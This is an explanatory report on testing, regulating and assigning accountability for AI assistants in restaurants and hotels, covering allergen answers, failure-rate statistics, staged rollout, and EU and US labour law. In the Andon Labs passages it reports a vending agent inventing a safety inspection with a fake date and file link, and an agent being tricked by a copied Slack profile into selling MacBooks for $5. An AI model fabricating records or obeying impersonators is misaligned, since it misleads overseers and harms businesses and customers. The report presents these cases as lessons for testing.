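Refusing to answer allergen questions, which seems the safest policy, works only if the assistant recognises them. A worker may ask only what is in the chocolate shake, without mentioning an allergy. Patty already helps workers recall ingredients, according to Deseret News (2026), and a worker can easily turn a list of ingredients into an allergen answer. Indirect questions are also harder to handle safely. In an example from *Keep It InMind* (2026), an AI system with a memory of its user answered a direct question correctly but ignored the user's tree-nut allergy when an indirect question involved macarons, which normally contain almond flour. A refusal also has to direct the worker to information that is easy to reach, because she may guess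 if the folder of labels is upstairs in the office.

With an approved record, the software looks up the dish in a table and plays the entry word for word, such as "Chocolate shake. Contains milk and hazelnut. Shared blender. Checked Monday." The chain can check the whole table instead of a sample. For a menu of 100 items and the 14 allergens that EU restaurants must declare, that means checking 1,400 yes-or-no entries, which takes a few days. Testing then mainly has to show that the assistant picks the right dish when someone asks about "the choc one". Because the entry includes the dish's name, the worker also has a chance to catch a mix-up.

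Free generation, in which the model writes its own answer, is the hardest to justify. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* advises against relying on a chatbot's recommendations alone and recommends checking current product labels, which a guest at a counter usually can't do. If 2% of the assistant's answers were wrong, a restaurant with five allergen questions a day would get a wrong answer about every 10 days. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* found that between 20% and 70% of meal plans, depending on the chatbot, included an incompletely described composite dish, such as a flan with no ingredients listed. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still lack information about which sauce the restaurant had just received.

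Many products fall between these designs, because a model looks up the record and then rewords it. *NGQA* (2024) tested models on questions about food and health. Factual errors were common when models answered without an outside source and occasional when the information they retrieved was noisy. Looking up the record helps, but a model that rewords the entry for the chocolate shake could still drop the words "shared blender". A chain that keeps a good record should therefore have the assistant read it out exactly, or have it refuse to answer if the chain can't keep the record up to date.

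### How many clean trials it takes

If an assistant fails at a rate *p* and the chain asks it *n* independent questions, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

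*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number of failure-free trials for several failure rates. The waiting times are for one restaurant with five allergen questions a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials | Time at one restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 20 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 16 years |

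Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 questions takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A chain of 500 restaurants would get that many questions in 12 days if each restaurant asked five a day. Somebody would have to check every answer, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. If the system fails once, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

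Kaur's conclusion is partly encouraging for testing, because a few hundred questions can rule out an assistant that is wrong once in 100 answers, and any vendor can afford a test of that size. Rarer failures are harder to detect. An assistant that misses an allergen once in 1,000 answers has a 74% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake, and its maker could then truthfully advertise a perfect score.

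Even a rate of one missed allergen per 10,000 questions may be too high for a large chain. If its 500 restaurants together handle 2,500 allergen questions a day, that rate means one missed allergen every four days on average.

Whether an evaluation finds failures also depends on how thoroughly people looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero adverse effects. A restaurant that counts only complaints would miss a guest who fell ill at home and blamed something else.

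### Test questions that resemble each other

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test questions are rarely independent. Suppose the chain reaches 30,000 questions by asking about 300 recipes in 100 wordings each. The assistant will probably fail nearly all 100 wordings about the fish burger if it has the wrong recipe, and pass them all if it has the right one. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.9, the design effect is about 90, so the 30,000 questions provide about as much evidence as 333 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate is then about 0.9%, or 1 in 110, instead of 1 in 10,000.

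*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of AI advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Because questions about the same rule are related, the test's several thousand questions provide only as much evidence as around 130 independent ones, a design effect of about 40. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar questions in every test set it examined.

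Repeating a question has some use, because a model may not give the same answer twice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested a small Google model by repeating the same harmful requests many times. The model failed to respond safely about 5.5% of the time even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from its output.

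Very low failure rates are possible on narrow tasks. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), two models made no mistakes in 100,000 trials on several types of question when researchers took the majority answer from eight attempts. When models did fail, they failed mostly on particular inputs. Testers should therefore spend much of their time on inputs likely to cause errors, such as new sauces and dishes with similar names, and keep a separate random sample to estimate the overall failure rate.

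The questions should also be typical of real use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A restaurant's test could easily have the same flaw. Someone writing test questions in an office types "Does the chocolate milkshake contain tree nuts?", while a worker in the lunch rush says "choc shake, nuts?" as a colleague shouts for more buns. If the assistant fails only when two people talk at once, 30,000 error-free trials in a quiet room set no upper limit on its failure rate at lunch. The chain could fix much of this by building its test from questions staff asked during a rush, with the background noise left in.

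### The food trade's own method

Restaurants already have a method for preventing rare but serious harm, called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Kitchens use it to find the steps at which food could become dangerous and control the hazards there, so they don't have to rely on testing finished meals. Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene*, the international reference text, reserves HACCP for significant hazards that ordinary good hygiene does not control. APCER, a certification company, lists seven HACCP principles. The examples below are invented.

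| Principle | Grilling chicken | Answering allergen questions by headset |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Bacteria survive in undercooked meat | The record lists no nuts, but the new sauce contains hazelnut |
| Find the critical control points | The grill | Unpacking a delivery |
| Set critical limits | 74°C in the middle | Label and record agree exactly |
| Monitor | The cook probes the thickest fillet | Whoever unpacks the sauce scans its label |
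| Correct | Keep cooking | Hold the sauce back and block answers about dishes that use it |
| Keep records | Temperature and time | Product, date and initials |
| Verify | A manager tests the probe in iced water | A manager compares ten bottles a week with the record |

An AI system could give instructions at several of these points. It can usefully remind the cook through a headset to probe the chicken, and tell her to keep cooking if the reading is 68°C. It should not replace the probe with a cooking time such as "grill for six minutes", or choose the temperature limit itself. According to Food Safety Magazine, the Codex text has called for validated limits since 2020, which means someone must have evidence that 74°C controls the hazard.

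The records also have to come from a source other than the AI. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), published in August of that year, before the company opened its café, describes seven vending machines that AI agents ran in company offices. An employee asked one agent, which ran on a small OpenAI model, for the latest monthly safety inspection. There had been no inspection, so the agent made one up. It gave a date, reported that the wiring met specifications and that minor wear on the hinges had been fixed, and linked to a file that did not exist. An agent that fills in a kitchen's temperature log could likewise invent readings on a day when nobody used the probe.

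HACCP suits allergens less well than bacteria. Cooks have no cheap probe to confirm that a blender is free of hazelnut, and *Food Allergy and Foodservice* reports that HACCP remains hard to apply to allergens in restaurants. A food safety officer might well treat the delivery check as ordinary good practice instead of a critical control point, but checking the product label matters more than how the check is classified. *Managing Food Allergies in Dining Establishments* recommends similar measures, including thorough reviews of recipes and labels, clear communication with suppliers and regular kitchen audits.

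The FDA, the US food regulator, suggests in its restaurant manual *Managing Food Safety* (2006) that the team planning food safety controls include cooks, dishwashers and waiting staff as well as managers. This is also good advice for planning an AI system's controls, because a dishwasher may be the only person who knows that nobody rinses the blender properly after nine o'clock.

### Introducing a system in stages

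A restaurant can collect much of its evidence without putting guests at risk by first running the assistant in shadow mode. Staff ask the shift manager their questions as usual, while the assistant also receives each question and logs an answer without playing it. If staff at each of 20 restaurants ask 50 questions a day, four weeks produce 28,000 pairs of answers. If the manager and the assistant differ on 4% of them, reviewing those 1,120 cases takes about 37 hours at two minutes each.

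A hotel would test a housekeeping app by comparing its choice of room with the dispatcher's. In both hotels and restaurants, this kind of comparison misses any error that the person and the software share, such as relying on the same out-of-date recipe. It also can't show how staff will behave once they hear the software's answers. For example, they may ask a headset questions that they wouldn't bother a busy manager with.

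A limited trial comes next. Verdict Foodservice reports that Burger King is testing AI drive-through ordering in fewer than 100 locations. Starbucks, by contrast, had put its stock-counting software in about 11,300 stores by the time it abandoned it. The choice of sites matters as much as the number. Owners who volunteer probably have good Wi-Fi and settled crews, so the chain should add some noisy kitchens and some with high staff turnover.

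During the trial, the company should record every override and the reason for it. Alibaba's researchers used such records to find impractical packing instructions. But a low override rate is ambiguous. If attendants replace only 2% of an app's instructions, the app may be good, or the attendants may be afraid of their manager. A hotel could find out by planting harmless errors, such as a ticket for towels in a room that already has plenty, and counting how many of the errors staff report. It would need to plant a fair number, because staff who report ten out of ten could still be missing up to 26% of such errors, by the same 95% standard as before.

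Evidence from a trial applies to the model that was running at the time. Andon's café showed how differently a new model can behave, and Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build on language models whose updates they don't control. A restaurant chain should therefore require its vendor to give notice of model changes and to keep the old version running until the chain has tested the new one.

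Re-testing takes much less work if the assistant reads out a record. The correct reply is already in the table, so a program can play 30,000 recorded questions and check the replies against it overnight. If the assistant generates its answers freely, a person has to judge each one, which takes another 500 hours for every new model. The chain should also add new questions each time, in case the vendor has adjusted its product to do well on the old ones.

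Before the trial begins, when they have no launch date to defend, managers should write down what would make them stop the assistant. For allergens, one confirmed miss could suspend those answers in every restaurant until someone finds the cause. Less serious errors need a threshold. Suppose the assistant normally gets one cleaning answer in 1,000 wrong and the 20 restaurants ask a total of 1,000 such questions a week. A rule to stop at four wrong answers in a week would cause a false alarm about once a year. If an update made errors five times as common, the rule would stop the assistant within a week 73% of the time. The rule works only if someone finds the wrong answers, so the chain has to keep checking for as long as it relies on the rule.

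A stopping rule is of little use if the kitchen can't manage without the headset, because a manager will be reluctant to switch it off during a rush. The restaurant needs a fallback, such as a dated printout of the allergen record at each station, and staff need to practice using it. Working without the headset for an hour a month would show whether new employees can find and read the printout. A hotel could do the same with paper room lists.

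### What standards ask for and what vendors publish

Hospitality vendors have begun to advertise certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI. To get one, a company must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, monitor them, audit itself and keep improving. The UK government lists the standard among those for process, management and governance, separately from those that set thresholds for a product's performance. A vendor can therefore hold the certificate without having shown that its assistant stays within any particular error limit, such as one wrong answer in 1,000.

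The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. It is closer to a safety case in some respects. Organisations that follow it should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document the conditions beyond which the results may not hold, and make somebody responsible for switching the system off if it performs badly, but they choose their own limits. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the EU's AI Act, covering subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

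Lolly was the first UK hospitality technology company to gain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, according to Eat Drink Sleep's *LOLLY ACHIEVES ISO42001* (2026). AltexSoft (2026), a travel and hospitality consultancy, announced in August that it was also certified, for its consulting and software development services. Other certificates concern data security. Unifocus, which makes hotel labour and operations software, holds ISO 27001. Visual Matrix, whose hotel software includes housekeeping, has passed a SOC 2 audit covering areas such as system access and data protection, according to Hotel Tech Report's *Visual Matrix Achieves SOC 2® Certification, Reinforcing Data Security and Platform Reliability*. Data security has no bearing on whether a system sends staff to the right room next.

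Some vendors promise accuracy without giving a figure. Loman's *Food Allergy Management in Restaurants* (2026) advertises an AI phone agent that answers callers' allergen questions, "ensuring accurate information is provided even when your staff is busy". Vendors may have test results that they share only with customers, so a restaurant should ask for them.

Andon's report on its vending machines may be the closest thing to public evidence of how such a system behaves. The company had other AI models watch the agents' messages, but admitted that these models often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was telling the truth. In one near miss, someone copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to approve the purchase. Andon concluded that its agents were not ready to manage businesses by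 themselves. The report includes no error rates, so a buyer could use it to decide what kinds of failure to test for, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

A vendor could fill that gap in a few lines by publishing how many independent questions it asked, how many answers were wrong, who checked them, and which model and recipe record it used. AI developers rarely do this either. Kaur looked through nine safety documents they had published and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

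## Legal duties towards staff who are directed by software

A hotel that starts using a housekeeping app in December 2026 has few legal duties specific to such software. The EU, California and the Australian state of New South Wales have passed relevant laws, but most of the new duties start later. Older laws on safety, breaks and privacy already apply, whether an app or a supervisor gives the instructions.

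| Rule | What it deals with | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, emotion ban | Inferring workers' emotions from biometric data | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI that assigns tasks by individual behaviour or evaluates workers | Passed; apply from 2 December 2027 |
| New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act | Health and safety risks from software at work | Passed; main duties had not begun by April 2026 |
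| California SB 7 | Advance notice, discipline and dismissal | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Signed; applies from 1 July 2027 |
| California AB 1883 | Inferring workers' emotions with AI | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Automated decisions, including assigning work | In force; employers already using such software have until 1 January 2027 |

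### The EU's high-risk category

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The entry on employment covers AI for hiring and for decisions about promotion, dismissal and the terms of work. It also covers AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission reads this entry broadly, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Employers may still use high-risk systems, but they and their vendors take on extra duties.

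Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the amendment had received the Council's final approval. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

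The Commission published draft guidance on the category on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. It does not seem to have published a final version, so its interpretation could still change.

### Two housekeeping apps

Two hypothetical apps show roughly where the category begins. One ranks rooms by guest status alone: VIPs first, then early arrivals, then everyone else. The other ranks rooms the same way but also records how long each attendant spends on a room and shows managers how she compares with her colleagues.

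Neither app is high-risk under the Act unless it counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The Act probably doesn't cover an app that only adds up points set by the hotel, such as 10 for a VIP and 5 for an early check-in, and sorts the rooms by their totals. Many housekeeping apps may fall outside the Act for this reason. Suppose, though, that both invented apps use machine learning to predict when guests will arrive.

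The ranking app would probably still fall outside the category, because it allocates tasks using facts about guests and the category concerns the behaviour and traits of workers. This is less certain if the app gives each room to the nearest free attendant, because her location depends partly on how she has worked that day.

The timing app is much more likely to be high-risk, since comparing attendants' speeds evaluates their performance. If it also gave extra rooms to the fastest attendants, it would be allocating tasks based on individual behaviour as well. Its vendor might argue that the AI only ranks the rooms, and that recording and averaging the times doesn't involve AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.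 This would stop a vendor from splitting one AI product into parts that look harmless, but it doesn't clearly settle how to classify an AI ranking combined with an ordinary timer.

A vendor can also claim an exemption on any of four grounds listed by the law firm Cuatrecasas: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. None of these applies if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their performance at work from their personal data, as the timing app does.

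The timing app at Hotel WCM would still be high-risk even if Dana, the dispatcher, checked and approved every ticket. According to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change what a system is for, although it can help to show that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory.

The vendor's stated purpose for the software matters more than the hotel's own description, but a hotel cannot rely on that purpose if it uses the software for something else. If the hotel bought the ranking app and adapted it to evaluate attendants, Article 25 could make it the provider and subject it to the heavier duties that the Act puts on vendors.

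The draft guidance also covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, such as hiring. A café in the EU that wanted an agent like Mona to recruit staff after December 2027 would need to plan for these rules.

The distinction between the two apps makes more sense as protection against unfair evaluation than against physical strain, which safety law covers. The ranking app could send an attendant from floor to floor all day without being classed as high-risk, while the timing app could be high-risk even if it gave her a sensible route.

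### What a hotel would have to do

If the timing app is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires its vendor to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Under Article 26, the hotel, which the Act calls the deployer, must inform the affected attendants and their representatives before using the app at work. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that role.

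Once the app is running, the hotel must:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- make sure that any data it controls, such as room status, is relevant and sufficiently representative for the app's purpose
- watch how the app performs, and suspend it and tell the vendor and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell attendants when the app makes or helps to make decisions about them.

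The six-month rule could require changes to existing products. Oracle's software, for example, purges its record of created and deleted task sheets after 30 days. If that record counted as one of the app's logs, a hotel would have to keep a copy for another five months.

The oversight duty sets no limit on how much one person may oversee. A hotel could train a supervisor, give her the power to change any ticket and still leave her too busy to check the tickets properly. An inspector could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but a hotel would be wise to set its own limit.

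EU hotels already have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires them to tell attendants what personal data the app collects and why. It also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Dismissing an attendant clearly has such an effect. Sending her to room 301 almost certainly doesn't, though a long run of such decisions that cut her pay might.

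### Polite phrases and tone of voice

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which is data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for small businesses.

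Software that turns speech into text and counts "please" and "thank you" probably falls outside this ban, because it analyses which words an employee used. Software that scores the warmth of her voice is much riskier for the company, because it infers something about her feelings from how she sounds, which is a bodily characteristic.

Under the Act's preamble, merely detecting a raised voice or a whisper does not count as recognising an emotion, which gives some support to a vendor who says that its software measures only pitch and loudness. But if the software labels the raised voice "angry", it infers an emotion, which is what the ban covers. "Friendly" is a harder label to classify because it can describe either a feeling or a manner, and an employee can sound friendly while feeling miserable.

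Burger King is training its AI assistant, Patty, to capture tone in the United States, where the EU ban on inferring workers' emotions doesn't apply. If it used that feature in Paris, showing managers only a restaurant-wide average might not be enough to comply with the ban, since the software could still have to infer each speaker's emotion before calculating the average.

California's AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state. It also bans collecting data from workers' nervous systems. The law sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the general rule described in California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) does not limit the ban to biometric data, so a system that judged from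 a transcript that an employee was irritated could break California's law without breaking the EU's. Software that only counted how often the employee said "please" would probably remain lawful.

An analysis by the California Assembly called the practices the bill targeted invasive and "scientifically questionable". Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health provider Kaiser Permanente, said her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software that scores her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). A drive-through worker with a cold might have the same problem.

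Enforcement may be weak. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, although a court can add damages. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, reports in its *Bill Tracker* that late amendments removed workers' own right to sue. A worker who suspects that her headset is scoring her mood will therefore depend largely on the state Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act.

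### Safety law

New South Wales has the most direct law on software that allocates work. Its 2026 Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a page from SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator. Both invented apps fit that definition, and so would a program that only adds up priority points.

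Section 21A, a new section of New South Wales work health and safety law, requires a business to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that allocating work by a digital work system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions among the risks businesses must manage. A hotel that cut the time allowed for cleaning each room would have to consider the strain on an attendant over a whole shift. The law firm Holding Redlich says a business remains responsible even when an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work, so the hotel could not avoid its duty by blaming the vendor.

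The Act also lets union officials with safety entry permits require a business to help them inspect the system if they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. An official who saw the app's settings could find out whether it counts floor changes when it sets workloads, which an attendant cannot learn from her phone.

The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but at first only the provisions for preparing guidelines on these inspections took effect. SafeWork NSW said that the other changes would start by proclamation after it published the guidelines. Holding Redlich read the Act differently and advised that the safety duties could start before the guidelines were published. *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, on the OHS Reps site for safety representatives, describes the Act's purpose as clarifying what employers must do. A hotel in Sydney should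 check whether a proclamation has followed, but has little reason to delay a risk assessment, because its general duty to protect workers already applies.

In the EU and the United States, employers' general safety duties already cover work assigned by software. An EU directive from 1989 requires employers to assess risks and adapt work to the individual, partly to reduce the harm from working at a predetermined rate. US federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The US duty is harder to apply to a list of rooms to clean, because an inspector would need to show that the pace of work was such a hazard.

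California has had a more specific rule for hotels since 2018. Hotels must evaluate housekeepers' injury risks, including an excessive work rate and too little recovery time between tasks. They must involve housekeepers in the evaluation and review it at least once a year. This regulation may be more useful than any of California's new AI laws to an attendant whose app assigns her too many rooms.

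### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025. It would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and required them to notify workers before using such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). He objected that the notice rules would cover even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software (Fisher Phillips, *California Governor Vetoes "No Robo Bosses Act"*).

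California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision and the employee must receive a written notice. The employee can then also ask for a description of the data about them. The bill omits the advance notice requirement in SB 7, an earlier bill by the same author, Senator Jerry McNerney.

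SB 947 has no general rule on assigning tasks. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version defined employment decisions to include job tasks, the assignment of work and productivity requirements, but the final law has no such definition. A hotel can therefore let either invented app choose every room without a person reviewing the choices.

One provision that might still apply to the room list bars employers from using an automated system to prevent compliance with labour or safety laws. From July 2027, Luz Nuñez, who works through her breaks for fear of missing her quota, could argue that an app with such a quota prevents lawful breaks. Her employer could answer that the app has a break button and that she pressed it. A court would have to decide whether a quota prevents people from resting if it makes them afraid to rest.

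One weakness of the duty to corroborate is that the reviewer may use the same data that produced the system's output. The attendant Olivia, for example, got into trouble because front desk staff had entered a guest's request an hour late. A reviewer who looked only at the app's timestamps would find the same delay and might think it confirmed the charge. The law forbids the employer to use the output if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, but the reviewer would have to ask Olivia or the front desk to reach that conclusion.

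It is also uncertain which housekeeping records the law covers. It applies to a process that issues a score, classification or recommendation, but not to calculators or databases. The timing app's comparison of attendants is probably covered if it comes from data analytics. A plain list of when each attendant tapped "finish" may not be covered, though a manager could use it just as easily to discipline someone.

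An employer that breaks SB 947 faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. Courts can add damages and legal fees. Earlier versions of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers bring their own claims, but the final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. In these cases, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

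### State rules that reach task assignment

California's privacy regulations treat the allocation or assignment of work as a significant decision, which can include assigning rooms to housekeepers through an app. The regulations apply to larger companies, including those with annual revenue above roughly $27 million. A company that lets software make significant decisions without human involvement must tell workers beforehand and, if they ask, explain how the software reached its result. Companies that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Workers generally cannot opt out of automated task assignment if the software works for its purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully.

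On this wording, even the ranking app could be covered if it sends attendants to rooms automatically. But a hotel with a dispatcher like Dana might be outside the rules if she understands the app's output, considers other information and can change the assignment. In the EU, by contrast, her involvement would not take the timing app out of the high-risk category. California's rules give hotels a reason to keep a person in charge of dispatch, although some may be tempted to keep one who simply approves whatever the app assigns.

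SB 947 leaves these privacy rules in place, along with California's warehouse quota law, which requires large warehouses to disclose their quotas and bans quotas that stop workers from taking breaks. The quota law would fit Nuñez's complaint well, but it does not cover hotels. In Illinois, a law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on the terms or conditions of employment. It might help attendants of one ethnic group who kept getting the rooms that took the most work, but not a whole staff with equally bad room lists.

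### What statutes and union contracts can secure

A statute can protect people who have no union, and it still applies when a contract expires or a hotel changes hands. But legislators have to write one rule for very different buildings. A law that limited an attendant's list to two floors would be easy to follow in a tower with 40 rooms per floor, but in a hotel with six rooms per floor, an attendant with 14 rooms has to work on at least three floors.

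A union contract can settle details such as the order in which housekeepers clean their rooms, which the Las Vegas agreements let them choose. The union and the employer can also amend the contract when a new version of the app causes a problem. But the employer has to agree to the terms, so a union with little power may get only a promise to discuss the software. Workers in a nearby hotel that the contract doesn't cover may get nothing.

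Unions want both laws and contracts to govern AI at work. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), said the new laws would help ensure human control over AI at work and limit surveillance. According to HR Dive, McNerney claimed that some of the hundreds of "bossware" products on sale had caused errors such as accidental dismissals. Rolf, writing for trade union negotiators in Europe, says bargaining can also protect employers, because vendors may sell them "snake oil".

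Few American labor rules were written with management software in mind. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center as saying there are "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management. This overstates the gap for California's hotels, which already had to consider housekeepers' work rate and give them breaks. However, a housekeeper may find it hard to prove a breach of the older rules if she cannot see how the app sets her workload.

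Employers' groups objected to SB 7 mainly because of its effect on business. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association warned that it could discourage companies from adopting technology and harm growth, according to Fisher Phillips. The cost of notices depends on how many programs need one. If 100 attendants each spend ten paid minutes reading a notice for one program, the hotel pays for about 17 hours of staff time. Notices for fifteen programs, including the rota and the stock list, would take 250 hours, and attendants would probably stop reading well before the last one. A single notice for all the software that sets workloads or records performance would meet most of this objection.

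The complaint about vagueness is stronger, and it also applies to the laws that passed. SB 947 does not define when an employer "primarily" relies on a system. A manager who reads a low score and then talks to the attendant for five minutes might or might not meet that description. It is similarly unclear whether the EU's phrase "individual behaviour" covers an app that picks the nearest attendant. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty with examples, as the Commission has tried to do, but a small hotel may still have to pay a lawyer to find out whether its app is covered.

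A union contract can be much more exact than a statute. It can require the hotel to turn off a specific software setting, or list the records that managers may not use for discipline. SB 947 lets a union contract waive the law if the contract does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A strong union could give up the general right to human review in return for a firm limit on rooms and floors. But the law does not specify how much protection the contract must give, so a weak union might give up that right for very little.

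## Accountability when an instruction causes harm

When an instruction from software hurts someone despite these laws and contracts, accountability is the duty to explain what happened, bear the blame, pay for the harm, and repair the system so that the same thing doesn't happen again.

These duties can fall on different people. A hotel owner who was away at the time may have to pay for an accident that only the software vendor can explain. If an attendant runs a cart over a guest's foot because her app gave her four minutes to reach a VIP's room, she causes the injury, but whoever set the time limit may deserve more of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a psychological model in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether a person was obliged and able to prevent it. It also distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility.

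The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used algorithmic management tools had at least one concern about them. According to a later OECD summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the most common concern was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, which 28% reported. The summary also found that 27% could not follow the logic of the software's decisions, and 27% said it did not adequately protect workers' health.

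These figures are not specific to hotels and restaurants, and they measure managers' worries rather than how many wrong decisions went unexplained. Nearly 90% of managers also said that their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, which means that many of the worried managers must work at firms with safeguards.

### A milkshake with sanitiser in it

In an invented example, a guest at a franchised burger restaurant drinks a milkshake that contains sanitiser and spends two nights in hospital. The evening before, a worker in her first month had cleaned the machine by following instructions from a headset assistant. The assistant gave her eight of the nine steps in the chain's manual, leaving out the final rinse. A week earlier, the company that develops the assistant's language model had released a version that gives shorter answers, and the software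 vendor had switched to it without repeating its tests.

| Who | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | That the machine needs a final rinse, if anyone had shown her | Asked a colleague |
| Shift manager | That she had never cleaned the machine before | Watched her do it |
| Restaurant owner, her employer | That new staff were learning the job from the headset alone | Trained them and kept the manual beside the machine |
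| Franchisor | That two other restaurants had reported missing steps that week | Warned every restaurant and switched off cleaning answers |
| Software vendor | That the new model dropped steps | Tested it first, or had the assistant read out the manual word for word |
| Model developer | That the new version shortened long instructions, though perhaps not that anyone used it to clean machines | Told its customers and kept the old version available |

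If any one of the six had acted differently, the guest would probably have been fine. Each is therefore a cause of the illness in some sense, so finding a cause doesn't settle who should answer for it. Considering each one's obligation and ability to prevent the illness narrows it down. The vendor had sold a product for giving cleaning instructions, and a one-night test would have protected every restaurant that used it. The franchisor had two warnings. The worker could have protected only one restaurant's guests, and only if she had known about a step nobody had told her about.

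The worker can explain what she heard, but only the vendor can find out why the assistant left out the rinse, and the vendor also has to fix it. If the owner fires the worker and changes nothing else, the assistant will give the next new employee the same eight steps, still without the rinse.

### Who pays the guest

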